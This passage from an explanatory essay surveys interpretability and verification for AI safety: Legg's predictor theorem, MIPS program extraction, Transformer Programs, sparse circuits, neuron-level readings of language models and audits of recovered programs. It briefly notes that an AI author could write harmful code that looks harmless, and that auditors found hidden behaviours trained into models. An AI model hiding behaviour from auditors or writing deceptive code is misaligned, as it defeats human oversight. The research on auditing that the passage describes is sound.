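The proof uses a sequence designed to defeat the predictor. At each step, a program asks the predictor for its guess and writes the opposite. Suppose the predictor starts with 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last symbol will repeat:

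| Symbols so far | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, an obvious pattern that this predictor gets wrong every time. A better predictor could learn this pattern, but a different sequence would defeat that predictor.

The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. But if the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, any sequence it fails to learn must have complexity above n. The predictor's complexity must therefore be at least about n.

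Wyeth applies this to language models. The training algorithm is fairly simple, but the trained model that people use is highly complicated and can pick up many new patterns from a prompt.

The theorem supports this argument less than it seems to. It concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, and Legg shows that a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros.

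The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce. Facts about tyres are unlikely to be harder to compute than that. The program is useless in practice, though, because it tries all possible programs and could need around 10^60 steps after 100 symbols. Legg's theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, so a short but very slow predictor is not an exception.

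A long program isn't necessarily opaque, since names, comments and repetition make a program longer and easier to read. Wyeth argues separately that a fully compressed object looks like random noise, because any visible pattern could be used to shorten it further, but engineers don't have to compress everything.

Legg's second main result is that, for any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a limit on n above which nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even when it does. He estimates that this limit would be around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. The result rules out proofs of very general learning ability, but not proofs that a program keeps to some narrower safety rule.

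### Readable goals with opaque knowledge

One reply to Byrnes is that people don't need to read everything an AI knows. It might be enough to understand how it uses its knowledge and what it is trying to achieve:

```
beliefs = learn(beliefs, observation)
action  = option with the highest goal(predict(beliefs, option))
```

Even if `beliefs` contains a billion entries, a reader can see that the system predicts the result of each option and picks the one that `goal` ranks highest. The reader can also check that learning never rewrites `goal`. Stockfish similarly has a readable search that relies on an opaque evaluation.

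Specifying the goal is easy in chess, because the program can recognise checkmate exactly from the position of the pieces. A goal such as avoiding harm has to refer to something inside `beliefs`, so people would have to interpret at least that part of the opaque knowledge.

The learned part might also do more than predict. Wyeth notes that the formula for training a language model is known exactly, but that knowing it isn't enough to establish what the trained model is optimising. He suspects that even the simplest learning algorithms would have the same problem once they became intelligent, and concludes that a short, elegant program isn't necessarily safe.

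As a compromise, the system could store what it learns in a standard format, with one entry per concept. Nobody could read a billion entries, but an auditor could search for the ones that affect a decision, as people search a database with SQL. This would help only if the entries had reliable names, and the concepts a system learns for itself don't come with names.

### How much code people can check

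Segerie and Gédéon concede that their code might be too large for people to audit alone. If each of their 10 million concepts arrived as a ten-line pull request that took ten minutes to review, reviewing them all would require about 830 years of full-time labour. A company with 1,000 reviewers could finish in ten months, so the reading itself is possible.

Interactions between the changes are a bigger problem. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs, and a fault may involve more than two concepts. Dividing the program into modules with few connections would remove most of these combinations, but only if the modules really are separate. The flower recogniser suggests that reviewers would have to test whether they are, because one part can compensate for another's mistake without any visible sign.

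Automatic tests would help. Segerie and Gédéon cite the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that rate, 100 million lines of code would need 59 billion lines of tests, which language models would presumably have to write. The tests would also rely on a simulation of the world, which Segerie and Gédéon expect to need deep learning to build because writing a complete one in plain code would be too hard. A readable program could then pass every test because the opaque simulator was wrong.

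Reviewers also can't assume that the author is honest, since a capable programmer can write harmful code that looks harmless. One commenter on the proposal therefore recommended strict limits on the code the AI may write, citing the rules of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. These require nearly every loop to have a fixed maximum number of iterations and forbid functions that call themselves. Cedar's designers similarly left out loops so that a computer could check rules written in the language. Stricter limits make the AI's "ordinary code" more like a DSL, and may make it harder to write a capable system.

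In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests that people needn't read the code. A person would write a formal specification, and an AI would write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a checker of about 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to read, can confirm that it is valid. In tests by Tegmark and colleagues, AI systems succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. Newer models probably do better.

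This means reviewers have to check the specification instead of the program. Tegmark's team is working on the messaging app Signal, where people can state many of the requirements exactly. For a robot that walks a dog, someone would have to define what the robot must never do to the dog, passers-by or traffic, and reviewers would have to notice anything missing from that list.

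## Reading programs out of trained networks

The case for DSLs assumes that a trained network stays opaque, and Krueger doubts that people will ever understand a capable one in simple terms. If engineers could train a network and then turn it into a program, they would not have to choose between the two beforehand. Researchers have done this with small networks for tasks such as adding binary numbers. Others have made networks easier to understand by restricting how they are built or trained, but this makes them less accurate or requires more computing power.

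### From hidden states to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis). Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering trained networks. MIPS examines the numbers inside a network and writes Python code from them, whereas the racing-car program only imitated a network's outputs.

MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

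```
new state = f(old state, input)
output    = g(new state)
```

For binary addition, the input is two ten-bit numbers, starting with the lowest bits. MIPS goes through these steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test example right. For addition, a hidden state of two numbers is enough.
2. Simplify the weights. As with the alarm network, many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS converts the network to a simpler set and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
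3. Record the hidden states and look for a pattern. For addition, 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, which is how many states two bits can have.
4. Label the clusters with bits, write f and g as lookup tables, and find short formulas that reproduce the tables. There are 24 ways to label four clusters, and MIPS keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

For addition, MIPS writes a short Python loop. In plainer notation, it does this:

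```
carry = 0
repeat for 10 columns:
    answer = c XOR d XOR carry
    carry  = 1 if the sum of c, d and carry exceeds 1, otherwise 0
```

In each column, `c` and `d` are the two bits to add, `carry` comes from the previous column, and XOR is the alarm rule. Adding 3 and 3 goes like this:

| Column | Carry in | c | d | Answer | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
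| Fours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is a two plus a four, or 6. The network learned this carrying method, the one children learn at school, from examples alone. A reader can see that the program drops the last carry, so 1023 + 1 gives 0.

Michaud and colleagues translated the program into Dafny, a verification language, and proved that it adds correctly. The proof covers only ten-bit numbers, although they write that it covers any binary numbers. There are about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so a computer could also have tested the network on all of them. The program is more useful for longer numbers, because nobody could test a network on every pair of 64-bit numbers, but an engineer can change the length from 10 to 64 bits and check the reasoning for a single column.

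Some networks store whole numbers instead of bits. For these, MIPS looks for a common step between the hidden values. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. The values are therefore 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 or 5, and the program can use those four whole numbers instead.

### Failed and unreadable programs

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote Python directly from examples of each task, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The comparison dates from January 2024, and current language models would probably do much better.

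The 30 failures are more important for the argument about opacity. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so in each failure the network passed its tests but MIPS could not extract a correct program from it. In tasks such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored information in continuous quantities, while MIPS is designed for separate states. For the difference between two absolute values, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted. Size doesn't explain every failure, since the network for addition in base 3 had a hidden state of two numbers, like the one for binary addition, and the network that tracked the largest number so far needed only one.

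A correct program can also be hard to read. Without the simplification step, the program for adding up the last five inputs updates its variables like this, where `x` is the latest input:

```
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
next_e = a + b - e - 187
```

Its output is 483 minus `d`. With simplification, the five variables hold the last five inputs and the output is `a+b+c+d+e`.

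Simplification does not always help this much. One of the tasks was AND, which returns 1 if both input bits are 1. A programmer would write `c and d`, but the program from MIPS also carries two variables, `a` and `b`, from step to step. It makes `b` true if the two inputs are equal. It makes `a` true in six cases, and the code spells out each one, starting with `not a and not b and c and d`. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the cases are:

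| Case | Old a | Old b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 if the new `a` and `b` are both true. This is correct because both become true when both inputs are 1, `a` becomes false when both inputs are 0, and `b` becomes false when the inputs differ. When the inputs differ, the new `a` depends on the old `a` and `b`, but this doesn't affect the output. A reader who didn't work through the cases might conclude that the output depends on earlier bits.

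### Transformers that convert to code

Another approach is to restrict a network before training so that it will be easy to convert into a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer uses attention heads to bring information from one position in a text to another. A Transformer Program keeps its information in separate, named variables. The basic kind of attention head finds the nearest position that matches a rule and copies one variable from it. Other components count matches or work as lookup tables.

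During training, a head can use a blend of several variables, but it is gradually restricted to one. A fixed procedure then converts the finished network into Python. The resulting programs are built from a few library functions for selecting and combining positions, so they resemble programs in a small DSL.

In one task, the input is a sequence such as `a1b2b2a`, and the network has to output the number that followed the last letter earlier in the sequence. The learned program has two heads. The first copies the preceding symbol to each position, which labels the 1 with `a` and each 2 with `b`. The second finds the nearest position labelled with the current letter, `a`, and copies its symbol, 1. In the printed code, one line makes position 9 attend to position 0 instead of position 8. The mistake is harmless because no sequence continues past position 9, but anyone extending the program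 to longer sequences would have to fix it.

Harder tasks gave longer programs. One that sorts up to eight symbols was right more than 99% of the time, but it has about 300 lines and a separate table of learned weights. One of its attention heads attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and a 4 when filling the later ones. Friedman and colleagues found a mixture of sensible strategies and brittle rules of thumb. A hand-written sorting program for the same kind of network needed two layers with one head each, while the most accurate learned one used three layers with eight heads each.

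The restrictions did not always reduce accuracy. A Transformer Program scored 76.1 out of 100 at finding names in news articles, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. But ordinary transformers did better on most algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program that training failed to find. They also acknowledge that learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and that people might question whether large ones are easier to understand than a network.

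### Networks with most of their connections removed

OpenAI's approach keeps the network but removes most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then deleted every part of the model that the task did not need, leaving what is called a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

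One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. In words, the circuit amounts to a two-line program:

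```
find the opening quotation mark
if its type is positive, write a double mark, otherwise a single one
```

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket. To use invented numbers, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40. If the threshold is 0.1, the model will use two brackets for the short list and one for the long list. The real model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had therefore done two of the four audit tasks by reading the network, since they found a fault and predicted when it would occur.

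Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way. They chose three tasks that looked simple, and interpreting the circuit for each took a researcher about a day. In early tests, they trained a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one. When they changed the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, and made the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type.

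A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Single neurons in large language models

For years, most researchers believed that ordinary language models could not be read neuron by neuron, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's activity into cleaner features. The second network only approximates the first, which creates another gap between the explanation and the model.

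That belief weakened in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In the open model Qwen3-32B, it estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had classed only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable.

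Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The percentages come from a preliminary audit, and Cammarata warns that they depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job.

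Researchers working with Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in November by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about a Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

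These findings mostly concern vocabulary. If they hold up, people can put the meanings of a large model's neurons into words, as they can with the terms of a DSL. But a description of the model in those words would still be far too long to read. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, concisely describable and predictable. When they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token, one model's predictions became only slightly worse, but that still leaves hundreds of neurons in every layer.

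The number of neurons needed also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number needed rose about twentyfold, even though the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against full reverse engineering in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A central objection is that a terabyte-sized model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They argue that researchers should study such models from the top down, as scientists study other complex systems. The later neuron findings weaken the view that the parts of a network are unreadable, but they don't show that an explanation of the whole network could be short enough to grasp.

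Partial reading can still be useful. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. An auditor using neurons can find a fault but cannot rule out others.

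### Several explanations for one network

Even a small network that people can study completely may not have a single explanation. In the experiments with the alarm rule, Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of ways to read one trained network as a set of logic gates. They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Two ways to write the rule are:

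```
A: (a or b) and not (a and b)
B: (a and not b) or (b and not a)
```

Formula A has an inner step, `a and b`, which is true when both sensors are on. Suppose a researcher keeps both sensors on but changes that step to false, the value it would have with only one sensor on. Formula A then gives an alarm. If some neurons in the network compute `a and b`, making the same change to them should also set off the alarm. This test is demanding because it checks the inner steps as well as the final output.

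Méloux and colleagues ran tests of this kind with two candidate algorithms on one small network. They found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and a set of neurons, including some for each algorithm. These explanations are incompatible because they differ on which steps the network performs or where. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that each did those layers' job perfectly.

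*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard methods found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

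MIPS can also yield more than one explanation of a network, since labeling the clusters differently can give different programs. But if engineers run the Python program instead of the network, they don't need to know which program describes the network best. The program's text determines what the system does, and an auditor can check that text directly. The network was only a means of finding the program, like the search that produced the three rules for predicting reoffending. This works only if the program performs well enough to replace the network, and nobody has extracted such a program from a large language model.

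### Tests for a recovered program

A program that replaces the network has to do the task correctly, even if it doesn't match the network. If the network keeps running and people only read the program, the program has to match the network on every permitted input, or an auditor may approve behaviour that the network doesn't have. A high test score is not enough in either case, as Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found when they audited Transformer Programs in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*.

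An extracted program has to be scored by running the program itself. Partway through training on addition, while its heads could still blend several variables, one network got 90.5% of answers completely correct, but the Python program extracted at that point got 14.2% right.

The test also has to count whole answers. Earlier studies had counted each symbol of an answer separately, which made some programs look much better than they were:

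| Task | Symbols right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Counting repeats | 100% | 100% |
| Addition with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Even the program with the perfect score, in the first row, had a fault. Its task is to replace each value with the number of times it appears, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. A verification tool found that the program answered 6 when the input was seven 4s. Lee and colleagues read the code and saw that it had correctly counted seven, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had needed a 7.

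They then tested a second network of the same design on all 335,922 inputs of up to seven values drawn from six symbols. The network was wrong on 42, all containing a value that appeared six or seven times. Only 222 inputs contain such a value, so a random test could easily miss the problem.

Adding a 7 to the list by hand would not have fixed the program, because the program also needs a learned weight for each possible answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the whole network five times. All five new networks got every input right. They tested the networks in their final form, not the printed Python, so applying the result to the Python assumes the conversion is exact.

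Reading was less helpful for ranking values by frequency. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should return 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. It chooses each answer by adding up scores, and these are the scores for the second place:

| Source of the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of 4s in the input | -8.584 | -1.445 |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

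The program counted the four 4s correctly, but each 4 lowers the score for answer 3 by about 2.1 and the score for answer 4 by only about 0.4, which reverses the order. A reader can trace the mistake to those two weights but can't tell from the program why they have those values or what they should be. Lee and colleagues trained a larger network on more data with more ties, and its program returned 4, 1, 1.

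A recovered program should also pass a test of whether readers understand it, since a correct program can be as confusing as the one for AND. Michaud et al. and Friedman et al. print their programs but report no such test.
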